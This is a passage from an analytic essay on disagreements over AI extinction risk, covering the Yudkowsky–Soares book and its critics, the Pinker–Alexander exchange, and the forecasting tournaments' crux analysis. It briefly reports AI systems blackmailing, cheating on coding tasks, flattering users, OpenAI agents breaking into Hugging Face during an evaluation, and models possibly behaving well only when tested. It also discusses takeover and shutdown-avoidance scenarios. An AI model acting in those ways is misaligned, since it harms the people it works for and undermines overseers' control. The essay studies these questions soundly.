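Marcus does better, but his argument that someone would always survive doesn't rule out a catastrophe that leaves people alive and permanently under an AI's control. His comparison with war has the same limit. Conquerors have rarely killed everyone they conquered, which is some comfort about extinction, but they have often ruled for centuries. He also argues that talk of doom has made the AI companies richer and more powerful, but that concerns the effects of such talk rather than whether the scenarios could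 happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor do best. They give no number, having argued elsewhere that nobody can estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. This is a fair objection to Compton's figure of three in a million. But anyone who advises a government against drastic measures must think the risk is below *some* level. Instead of a probability, they could offer something like a safety factor by saying how capable AI would have to become before audits and limited access stopped working.

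### From a joke to a list of premises

Many people who fail the first test have a premise in mind but haven't stated it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to recover such premises from hundreds of interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. They used several language models to find each speaker's conclusions and list the premises behind them, including unstated ones that the argument needed. Each premise was labeled as a fact, a forecast, a definition, a causal claim or a value. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

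The models found 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which depended on at least one premise that the speaker had left out. Of all the conclusions, 209 were about existential risk from AI. When the models paired optimistic conclusions on this subject with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs. The two sides mainly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, which are questions that evidence can help to answer. They seldom disagreed about what AI can do now.

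For example, Yann LeCun thinks that AI's catastrophic risks are overstated, and one of his lines of argument has four premises:

1. People will have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them.
2. These assistants will block manipulation, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.
3. Throughout history, countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough.
4. Breakthroughs in AI will spread quickly, so nobody will keep a decisive lead.

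A reader can now attack the weakest premise. Premise 3 is a continuity argument, and nuclear missiles are a difficult case for it because, after more than sixty years of trying, no country can reliably stop a large missile attack.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. One of his premises is that nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. This supports his conclusion that nobody can guarantee safety forever, but it doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, since nobody can guarantee that a plane won't crash either. Yampolskiy would answer with another of his premises, that there is no second chance after an existential disaster.

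Anyone can do the same by hand with a joke. In his 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen wrote that AI is no more likely to come alive than your toaster. Written out, the argument is roughly this:

1. Only living things, which evolved by competing to survive, have goals.
2. AI is code that people write, own and run, so it isn't alive.
3. It won't come alive later.
4. Something without goals won't try to kill anyone.

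These premises imply that AI won't try to kill people, so Andreessen's joke contains a real argument. Most people who warn about AI would accept premises 2 and 3. They would reject premise 1, because a chess program isn't alive but plays as if it wants to win, and an opponent who ignores this will lose. Andreessen could reply that a chess program has no goals outside the game. That would be a better argument than the one about the toaster, and researchers could test it on AI systems that do long tasks in the real world.

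Koçak and her colleagues assume that each speaker means to be coherent, so when they rebuild his argument, they may credit him with a better one than he had. This is harmless for a reader who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, but it makes their method a poor guide to how carefully the speaker thought.

### Can anyone test the case for doom?

Those who warn of catastrophe should face the same tests. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Marcus calls the best attempt he has seen. Two months later, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work with AI, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They say openly that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, which gives them an interest in the book being wrong.

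They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of setting out their premises clearly. The chapter on why an AI would end up with the wrong goals includes a roughly 800-word conversation between two aliens and the story of an imaginary AI called Mink, but almost no research on real systems.

Barnett and his colleagues' most serious objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is that no observation could count against it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is very weak evidence of its goals, because its developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and his colleagues reply that you could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. She might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but they argue that you should eat the cookies unless you have specific evidence of a plot.

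Barnett and his colleagues are right that friendly chatbots don't support the book's theory, but by the same argument they don't refute it either. If a chatbot would be friendly whether or not its goals were dangerous, its friendliness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the prior unchanged. The comparison with cookies helps their case less than it seems to. You can trust a coworker's cookies because the prior probability of poison is very low. People have eaten their coworkers' baking for generations and very few were poisoned, but we have no comparable record for superintelligent AI.

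The two sides also disagree about what *unfriendly* chatbots show. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which AI systems blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks, flattered their users or praised Hitler, and take these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and his colleagues answer that these behaviors are all thoroughly human. But a system that learned from human writing will probably misbehave in human-looking ways whatever its goals are, so these cases don't favor either theory much. Each side would have to name some behavior that its own theory rules out. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the essay also appeared, thought the question was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals would be dangerous too.

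Barnett and his colleagues are more persuasive when they attack a particular premise. The book argues that evolution "trained" people to have children but produced creatures who like ice cream, so training an AI will also produce goals that nobody intended. They object that evolution can only adjust genes, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think bringing up a child is a closer comparison, since a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will almost certainly condemn it too. This objection passes the first two tests because it names a premise and gives a mechanism, but it isn't conclusive. The medieval Church taught that interest was a sin, and bankers became very good at hiding it in currency exchanges. They had learned not to be seen charging interest, and people who worry about AI training expect the same kind of result.

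Barnett and his colleagues also reject the claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that every safety method has to be tested on AI too weak to kill everyone, and then has to work the first time on AI that could. Barnett and his colleagues expect a long period in between, when AI will be like Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't take over the world. OpenAI made its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them, and Barnett and his colleagues expect this to continue. The two sides disagree about whether faults in weaker systems resemble the faults that matter in stronger ones. Researchers can check part of this now by testing whether a fix for one generation of models still works in the next.

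Another commenter on the forum defended the book's method. He argued that if a danger arises only in very capable systems, it is silly to reject a logical argument for it because today's systems don't show the danger yet. He added that when researchers do produce the behavior in an experiment, people call the experiment artificial. LA-602 supports him up to a point, since it was also a theoretical argument about something nobody had seen. But LA-602 relied on well-tested physics, identified its least certain number, and called for someone to measure it.

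The book's main claim is strictly falsifiable, since it would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and people survived. Nobody wants to run that test, so readers have to judge a long theoretical argument that has had few others. The formula for flawed arguments lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. Suppose extinction is 99% likely if the argument is sound and 5% likely if it is flawed, and there is a 30% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then about 71%. Someone who accepted those numbers would still be terrified, but could no longer agree with the book's title, which presents extinction as certain.

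## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander in autumn 2026

People who argue about AI in public usually add jokes, insults and remarks about each other's friends, and readers have to work out how much of the argument holds up without them. Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander both did this often in autumn 2026. Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has written popular books on language and the decline of violence. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who had helped write *AI 2027*.

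### Three open letters

Pinker and Alexander had been on good terms. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, ranked Alexander's essays above 99% of the opinion pieces in the mainstream media. But on September 20, 2026, Alexander responded to some of Pinker's social media posts about AI by challenging him on X to a public debate with money at stake. Alexander wrote that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous". In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that everyone should laugh them out of the room.

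Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), comparing the challenge to a duel in which he will fire his pistol into the ground. He thinks formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, reward zingers, and depend too much on who is in the audience. His side won the only one he had done, in which Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. He likes bets, but thinks people should bet on predictions that can be checked, not on how an audience will vote.

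Alexander soon replied with his own open letter. He agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth but says that finding the truth was never the purpose. He wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. He promises to answer Pinker's arguments first and attack his honor afterward.

Pinker's second letter, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out on November 23. Its first heading is "Really? Really?", and it begins with the ending of *AI 2027*, in which drones hunt down the last survivors. By November 27, Pinker had also been a guest on Michael Shermer's podcast. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, Shermer (2026) introduces the episode by asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power, and where the precise-sounding estimates of extinction come from.

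### Is intelligence one quantity?

Pinker had published much of his case eight years earlier, in his book *Enlightenment Now*. He objects there, and again in his first letter, that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, smart humans, AI and finally a superintelligence that knows everything. He thinks that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment, however clever it is.

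Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will surpass people. He says his argument needs nothing more philosophical than this. He also offers evidence that abilities tend to rise together. Pinker himself has written about the finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Alexander cites similar findings for rats, primates and birds. He also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI models' test scores.

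The single factor explains 80% of the variance, but it predicts individual scores only roughly. If models' scores on a test typically fall 20 points above or below the average, guesses based on each model's value on the factor would still typically miss by about 9 points. This is because the unexplained 20% of the variance leaves an error about 45% as large as the original spread (the square root of 0.2 is about 0.45). Models have a general level of ability, but also considerable strengths and weaknesses of their own.

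Abilities can also rise together without being the same thing. Children get taller and learn more words as they grow up, but height doesn't improve their vocabulary. In AI the common cause is probably scale, meaning network size and the amount of training data, as Alexander himself says. He speculates that the number of neurons plays the same role in animals. Elephants complicate this idea, since they have about three times as many neurons as people, although nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. His forecast doesn't depend on this speculation, only on AI companies continuing to increase scale and abilities continuing to improve as a result.

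The political commentator Richard Hanania draws a different lesson from *g*. In an email discussion with Pinker, he suggested that arguments over IQ had primed people to imagine intelligence as a linear scale that includes every species and machines. This may explain why some people believe in the scale, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, and Alexander has given evidence for his version.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, published in December 2026, makes a more precise objection to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast. He ranked GPT-2 as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler, and extended the line to AGI by 2027. The line makes sense only if the steps between grades are equal amounts of something, and nobody has established that they are. This is a good objection to using the line to predict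 a date. It weakens Alexander's argument less, because he mostly needs to know which system is ahead, and people can judge that without a measuring scale, just as they could tell which of two things was hotter before thermometers existed.

But even a ranking can depend on how you weight each skill. In an invented example, people score 100 at each of planning, persuasion and hacking. An AI that scores 60, 90 and 300 is smarter than people only if hacking counts for enough. A later AI that scores 110, 150 and 900 is smarter whatever the weights.

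Alexander makes this point with a 2017 parody in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They say that size, like intelligence, isn't one quantity, since a snake can be many feet long but only inches high. Yet a cruise ship is bigger than a person. The parody counters the claim that superhuman intelligence is impossible because intelligence has many parts. Pinker can accept this and still doubt that AI will surpass humans in every part that matters.

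Alexander expects AI to overtake people eventually, even at the things it is worst at. He grants that progress will level off someday, but says there is no compelling reason to think it will do so at any particular point, including just below human level. But progress might level off around human level because language models learn first from human writing, and a system that imitates people may not get much better than the people it imitates. Companies can get around this in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check millions of answers and reward the correct ones. This is harder in diplomacy or military strategy, where an answer may take years to check.

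Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is strongest in cases like these, and the correlation between test scores doesn't weaken it. A machine that designs a drug must wait for the drug's effects on patients, while one that attacks a computer network can fail and try again within seconds. The need for experiment is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that an AI could invent entirely new physics in a week, but a poor reason to doubt that one could break into banks.

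In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews the philosopher Tim Crane, who thinks that arguments about intelligence hide other arguments people should be having. In this dispute the hidden argument is about which skills an AI would need to beat people who were trying to stop it. Premise 1 lists research, planning, persuasion and hacking. Pinker and Alexander could avoid the word "intelligence" by going through that list one skill at a time.

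### What Pinker got wrong about language models

Alexander reminds Pinker of three times he doubted that language models would get much smarter. The first was in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The second was in 2022, when Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't correctly answer how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another. Alexander predicted that later versions would get such questions right. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, and GPT-4 then did.

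The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took part in the emails behind that dispute. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* he recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. The blunders were real, but they poorly predicted what the next model would do. Pinker and Aaronson returned to the subject that July, in an exchange that New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) covered.

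In 2023 Pinker pointed out that chatbots still couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially", he wrote. This is less clearly wrong than Alexander implies, because it is a claim about the rate of progress, which depends on the measure. The same models can improve linearly on a test, gaining the same number of points every year, and exponentially in the length of the jobs they can finish, which keeps doubling. To judge Pinker's prediction, someone would first have to say which measure he meant.

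After three mistakes, Laplace's rule would give a fourth doubt of the same kind a 20% chance of being right, but three cases are very few. An opponent also picked them, and Alexander himself explained in his essay on the coffee panic why hand-picked examples prove little. This list is better than most because all three items are one man's answers to nearly the same question. It is a good reason not to take Pinker's word that AI is about to stop improving, but his reasons still have to be judged on their own.

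Pinker seems to accept the main point. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which summarizes an article by the news site The Decoder about his first letter, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become. Alexander's reply succeeded on this question because he had made a prediction, events supported it, and Pinker has conceded most of it.

### Does a clever machine want to dominate?

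According to IT之家, Pinker wrote in his first letter that scenarios like the paperclip maximizer confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He could be right about AI's goals even if he is wrong about how capable it will become.

*Enlightenment Now* argues that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that it doesn't determine what the goal is. In people it comes with ambition and aggression because natural selection is a competition, and our ancestors left more descendants if they won. AI has no such ancestry because engineers design it. On this view, a person who assumes that a smart machine will want to rule is projecting human history onto it.

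Most people who fear AI agree with the first half of this, that intelligence can serve any goal, which they call the orthogonality thesis. But they reach the opposite conclusion because of premise 3 (keeping power helps achieve most goals). Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* objected to Pinker's phrase "alpha-male lust for domination" for this reason. One, who called himself a huge fan of Pinker's books, was sad that Pinker still didn't seem familiar with the argument after years of debate.

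The readers are right that Pinker's reply misses this version of the scenario. The reply fits the paperclip maximizer especially badly, because that machine takes over the world only to make paperclips and has no desire to dominate anyone.

Pinker could better object that people usually ask for something limited, such as a thousand paperclips by Friday for under $50. Unlike an instruction to "make as many paperclips as possible," such a request has a natural stopping point. A machine with a limited goal gains very little from conquering the world and might lose a lot by trying. People worried about catastrophe can answer that even a limited goal may be easier to reach with a bit more access than the machine is supposed to have. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on an evaluation, and nobody needs to suppose that they lusted after anything to explain the break-in.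 Singal notes that OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. But breaking into one company to do better on a test is a very long way from exterminating humanity, and the two sides disagree about whether more capable systems would go much further.

### Common sense and careful engineers

*Enlightenment Now* also objects that the scenarios contradict themselves, because they describe an AI brilliant enough to rearrange matter but so dim that it misunderstands an order for paperclips. Pinker argues that intelligence includes working out what people mean and balancing it against their other wishes.

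This objection has held up in one respect, because language models usually understand what people mean, and stories about a machine that takes every order literally now seem dated. But understanding an instruction is different from caring about it. A student who copies an essay from the internet knows that the teacher wanted him to write it himself. People who fear AI have made this reply for years. It moves the dispute to premise 2, about whether training makes a system share its developers' goals or merely recognize them.

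Pinker's other objection in *Enlightenment Now* was that engineers develop AI in small steps, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it to make it safer, as they do with any technology. He argued that they wouldn't hand control of the world to an untested machine. This was a reason to doubt premise 4 (people fail to correct the system in time), and it relied on how engineers had behaved in older industries.

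The most important concession in Pinker's first letter, as reported by IT之家, is that he hadn't expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. He finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had been warning about the danger. He was also wrong about language models, but that technology surprised many experts. How companies behave is a question about people, on which a psychologist's opinion should be worth more. His error about the companies also weakens his main explanation of why a dangerous system wouldn't get loose.

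Pinker still doesn't concede that AI will kill everyone. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, clear responsibility and human control, and he thinks doomsday stories don't help with any of this. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (Freitas-Groff, 2018) answered an earlier version of this complaint by arguing, reasonably, that a small number of people working on alignment could hardly be a serious problem. By 2026 the group was larger and better known, and the question of whether its warnings do harm deserved a better answer than it did in 2018.

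Alexander wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down, according to IT之家. He and Pinker therefore agree on more than the tone of their letters suggests. If Pinker thinks terrorists could use AI to start a pandemic, he already accepts that the weapon in the last scene of *AI 2027* might be possible in some form. He rejects the idea that an AI would decide to use it. A poorly restrained AI could also do great harm without deciding to, so Pinker needs his safeguards to work even if he is completely right about dominance.

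### Honor, friends and tone

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (March 2023) reprints a passage in which Pinker says that the people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and add "one dubious assumption after another". He says they share a bad habit, "not to mention membership", with parts of the Rationality and effective altruism movements, which he thinks went wrong when they moved from fighting malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

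The remarks about membership and the galaxy add nothing to the argument. The rest is Shermer's complaint about a long chain of ifs, which is fair regardless of who the members are. To turn that complaint into a rebuttal, Pinker would have to say which link is weak and why, as he does when he writes about intelligence and dominance.

The phrase about alpha males is harder to separate from Pinker's argument. In a 2015 essay for the website Edge, he wrote that AI dystopias project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto intelligence, and wondered why nobody expected AI to develop along female lines, able to solve problems without wanting to dominate anyone. This may be part of what Alexander had in mind when he complained that Pinker attributes the fear to being male. Pinker makes a real argument, that something can be intelligent without wanting to dominate, and adds a guess about why men miss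 this, which the argument doesn't need.

Pinker denies attacking anyone, and writes that he has never criticized Alexander publicly, let alone called him "paranoid" or a "weird moron". But Alexander complained that Pinker had insulted "us" and passed on other people's insults. Pinker could have insulted the movement without naming Alexander, one of its best-known members, so his denial doesn't address the complaint. He also stands by calling most doomsday scenarios "preposterous", and says that attacking an idea isn't attacking a person. That distinction is fair, but it would only defend "preposterous", not a remark about someone's lifestyle.

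Pinker's critics have questioned his scholarship as well as his reasoning. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Torres says that the chapter in *Enlightenment Now* takes at least two quotations completely out of context and attacks "a small village of straw men". Misused quotations would be a reason to check Pinker's others, but the straw-man charge matters more to his argument, because refuting a weak version of a scenario does not refute a stronger one.

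Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and imagines watching him squirm. His case that abilities rise together would be just as strong without these remarks, and it would probably persuade more people, because readers who like Pinker would have one less reason to stop reading. Alexander's view in 2019 of how to treat Pinker was the opposite, and it was good advice. In a passage from that year in Stafforini's *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, he asks why anyone would worry about whether to respect Pinker, whom he describes as "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for other people to evaluate. Alexander could answer that someone who reaches millions of readers should be honest with them and that it is fair to point out when he isn't, but that would still be an argument about Pinker, not about AI.

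Pinker opens his November letter by inviting readers to laugh. He quotes the story's biological weapons and drones, adds a comic song by Tom Lehrer about nuclear war, and then reports that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, higher than the chance of Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. The comparison with Rubio makes the number easier to grasp, but the number covers every way AI might kill everyone, and the story is only one of them. If a reader gives the story's ending a 1% chance and then decides that it is impossible, a total risk of 20% falls to 19%.

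Alexander gave the higher figure in 2023 and the lower one in June 2026, so the two aren't quite a range, either. He seems to have become less worried while AI became more capable. Pinker could have asked him why, a more interesting question than whether drones could find every submarine.

Pinker also writes that 2027 is "about six weeks from now". He correctly adds that it was only the authors' modal year, but that was for very advanced AI. In the passage he quotes, the extermination takes place in mid-2030. A hurried reader could easily think that Alexander expected to be dead by the end of 2027.

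### Bets they could make

Pinker said in September that bets should be about predictions someone can check, and he and Alexander disagree about several. Alexander expects GPT-7, 8 and 9 to be better than GPT-6 in all areas. Pinker could name a few skills he expects to lag because practice or experiment is slow, such as negotiating a treaty or running a company for a year. If those skills improved as quickly as programming, his claim that intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms would be hard to defend. If they barely improved over three generations, Alexander would have to explain why the weakest skills weren't catching up.

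A bet about dominance would be harder to design. Researchers could give each new model a task that it can finish with the access it has, but more easily by taking access it wasn't given. If successive models took the extra access less often, Pinker would have some evidence that engineers can build capable tools that don't seek power. Alexander might object that a capable enough model would detect the test and behave well during it. So he would have to say beforehand which result would lower his 20%, and Pinker which result would make the scenarios less preposterous.

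## Where forecasters who know the arguments still disagree

Pinker and Alexander argued by open letter, so neither had to spend weeks studying the other's evidence or write down what would change his mind. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, has paid skeptics of AI catastrophe and people who worry about it to do both. If the skeptics doubted AI catastrophe only because they hadn't heard the case for it, this should have reduced their doubts.

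### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The rest were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with FRI, says participants forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning.

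Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median estimates for AI:

| By 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts were more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and pandemics too, but the gap was much wider for AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

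The superforecasters' record is a limited reason to side with them because it covers short horizons, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* acknowledges. In one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Someone very good at predicting next year's elections may have no special skill at predicting events in 2100.

### Does ignorance explain the doubt?

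In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He doubted that people could absorb these arguments in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he had spent so much time on the forum LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype. He was unprepared to argue with them.

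Severin Field looked for such ignorance among the 111 AI experts he surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 3 (keeping power helps achieve most goals). The experts who knew the least about such concepts were also the least concerned.

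This may mean that ignorance causes skepticism, but the same pattern would appear if skepticism caused ignorance, since few people study a danger they don't believe in. Something else could also cause both. For example, an expert with friends in AI safety will probably pick up both their vocabulary and their worries. People who can explain what a "Saturn return" is are surely more likely than others to believe in astrology, but that doesn't show that an astronomer who learned more about astrology would come to believe in it.

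Vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because an engineer may have thought hard about whether a machine would resist being switched off without learning the term for that problem.

Testing whether the arguments change minds would require giving them to a randomly chosen group of skeptics and comparing that group with skeptics who didn't get them. FRI's next project gave skeptics the arguments but didn't make that comparison.

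### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, FRI brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, and published the results in March 2024. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Psychologists call this format an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds.

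The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the concerned group spent a median of 31. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (a foundation that funds AI safety work) and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarize the other's position.

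| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| At the end | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the arguments may have contributed little to the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

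In a survey afterward, each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did. Rosenberg and colleagues count this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding isn't the main reason for the disagreement. Some participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and a person can summarize an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. Asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

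The project shows that people can engage with the arguments seriously and at length and still be skeptical. It doesn't show how often this happens, because FRI chose skeptics who had taken part in the 2022 tournament and still put the risk of extinction below 1%. Anyone the tournament had persuaded would not have qualified. The concerned participants were also a selected group, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

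FRI defined the catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. The skeptics' 0.12% therefore excludes some scenarios that this report counts as catastrophes, such as billions of people living permanently under an AI's control. When FRI asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

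### What a crux is worth

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers might change someone's mind. FRI collected forecasts on the most promising. Nearly all would have an answer by 2030. To rank them, Rosenberg and colleagues needed a measure of how much someone would learn from an answer.

In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. She will raise her estimate to 28% if that happens and lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these two estimates average 20%, as they must. If they averaged 25%, she would already have reason to raise her estimate to 25%.

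Her estimate will rise by 8 points or fall by 4.3, an average change of 5.6 points. FRI uses a logarithmic measure instead, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. The calculation starts with the uncertainty in a forecast *p*:

H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

This measure of uncertainty is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's uncertainty is 0.2173 now. After she learns the answer, it will be either 0.2575 or 0.1888, which averages 0.2128 when weighted by the probability of each answer. The question's *value of information* is the expected drop in her uncertainty, 0.0045, or about 2% of its current level. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would remove all of her uncertainty.

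So a question that would shift Alice's estimate by more than five points is only a fiftieth as valuable to her as the oracle would be. It would still have ranked among the better questions for the concerned group. A question has no value to her if no answer would change her estimate.

The measure also weights each answer by its probability, so a shocking event can be a poor crux if it is unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. But they gave this only about a 0.2% chance, so they expected to learn almost nothing from finding out whether it happens.

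### Which answers would bring the two sides together

A second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much learning the answer to a question should shrink the disagreement between two people. FRI calculated it for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned participant. The table shows the median pair's result for some of the questions. A negative number means the pair should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

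| Question | Share of the disagreement removed |
|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 5.4% |
| Can a robot build a detailed model car from written instructions? | 2.8% |
| Do two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year? | 2.1% |
| Does an AI write and release better AI-writing software without being asked? | 1.6% |
| Does American economic growth average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030? | 0.1% |
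| Does AI alone write published academic reviews and top-ten apps? | 0% |
| Does the world economy grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070? | −5.3% |
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | −10.3% |

The first question, about tests by the evaluation group METR or a similar organization, was the best. It would reduce disagreement more than any other question for 33 of the 121 pairs, and a quicker version of it came first for another 16. But it would remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

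For this question the median pair were a skeptic whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, at 22.9%. If the evaluators find these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and the gap would *grow* to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael would go down to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Blake would hardly move either way. Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, and FRI uses a compromise of 22%. Weighted that way, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one less than it is now. (FRI's logarithmic scale makes the reduction slightly larger.)

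Yael doesn't expect the gap to narrow, because the possible rise and fall cancel out when weighted by Yael's own probability of 31.5%, as they did for Alice. The expected narrowing comes from Blake's belief that the evaluators probably won't find anything, in which case Yael will become less worried. Across the two groups, too, most of the expected agreement comes from the worried group becoming less worried if years pass without alarming events.

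Participants split on the last question in the table because they trust different authorities. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if the alignment researchers became much less worried, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change theirs. The skeptics' best question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Participants probably meant that anything able to convince people whose judgment they trusted would convince them too, not that they would simply copy those people.

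Ordinary economic growth had no value as a crux for the median person in either group, which bears on deBoer's wager. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and the danger, and 4% growth wouldn't have surprised them much. Even explosive growth would not settle the matter. Of the 22 participants, ten thought that growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four saw no difference. Such growth might mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control powerful AI.

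These numbers are rough. With so few participants, chance alone could change the order of many questions. Forecasters also contradicted their earlier answers when they had more time. In ten-minute forecasts, the two deadly incidents would have raised the median concerned participant's estimate to 37%, but after about an hour's thought, the same incidents would have lowered it to 17%.

### A thousand years instead of eighty

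Despite the gap between their headline figures, both groups thought it very likely (90% for the skeptics, 88% for the concerned) that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Both therefore largely accepted premise 1 (AI that surpasses people at the work that confers power), at least for mental work.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

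| When one of these outcomes first happens because of AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
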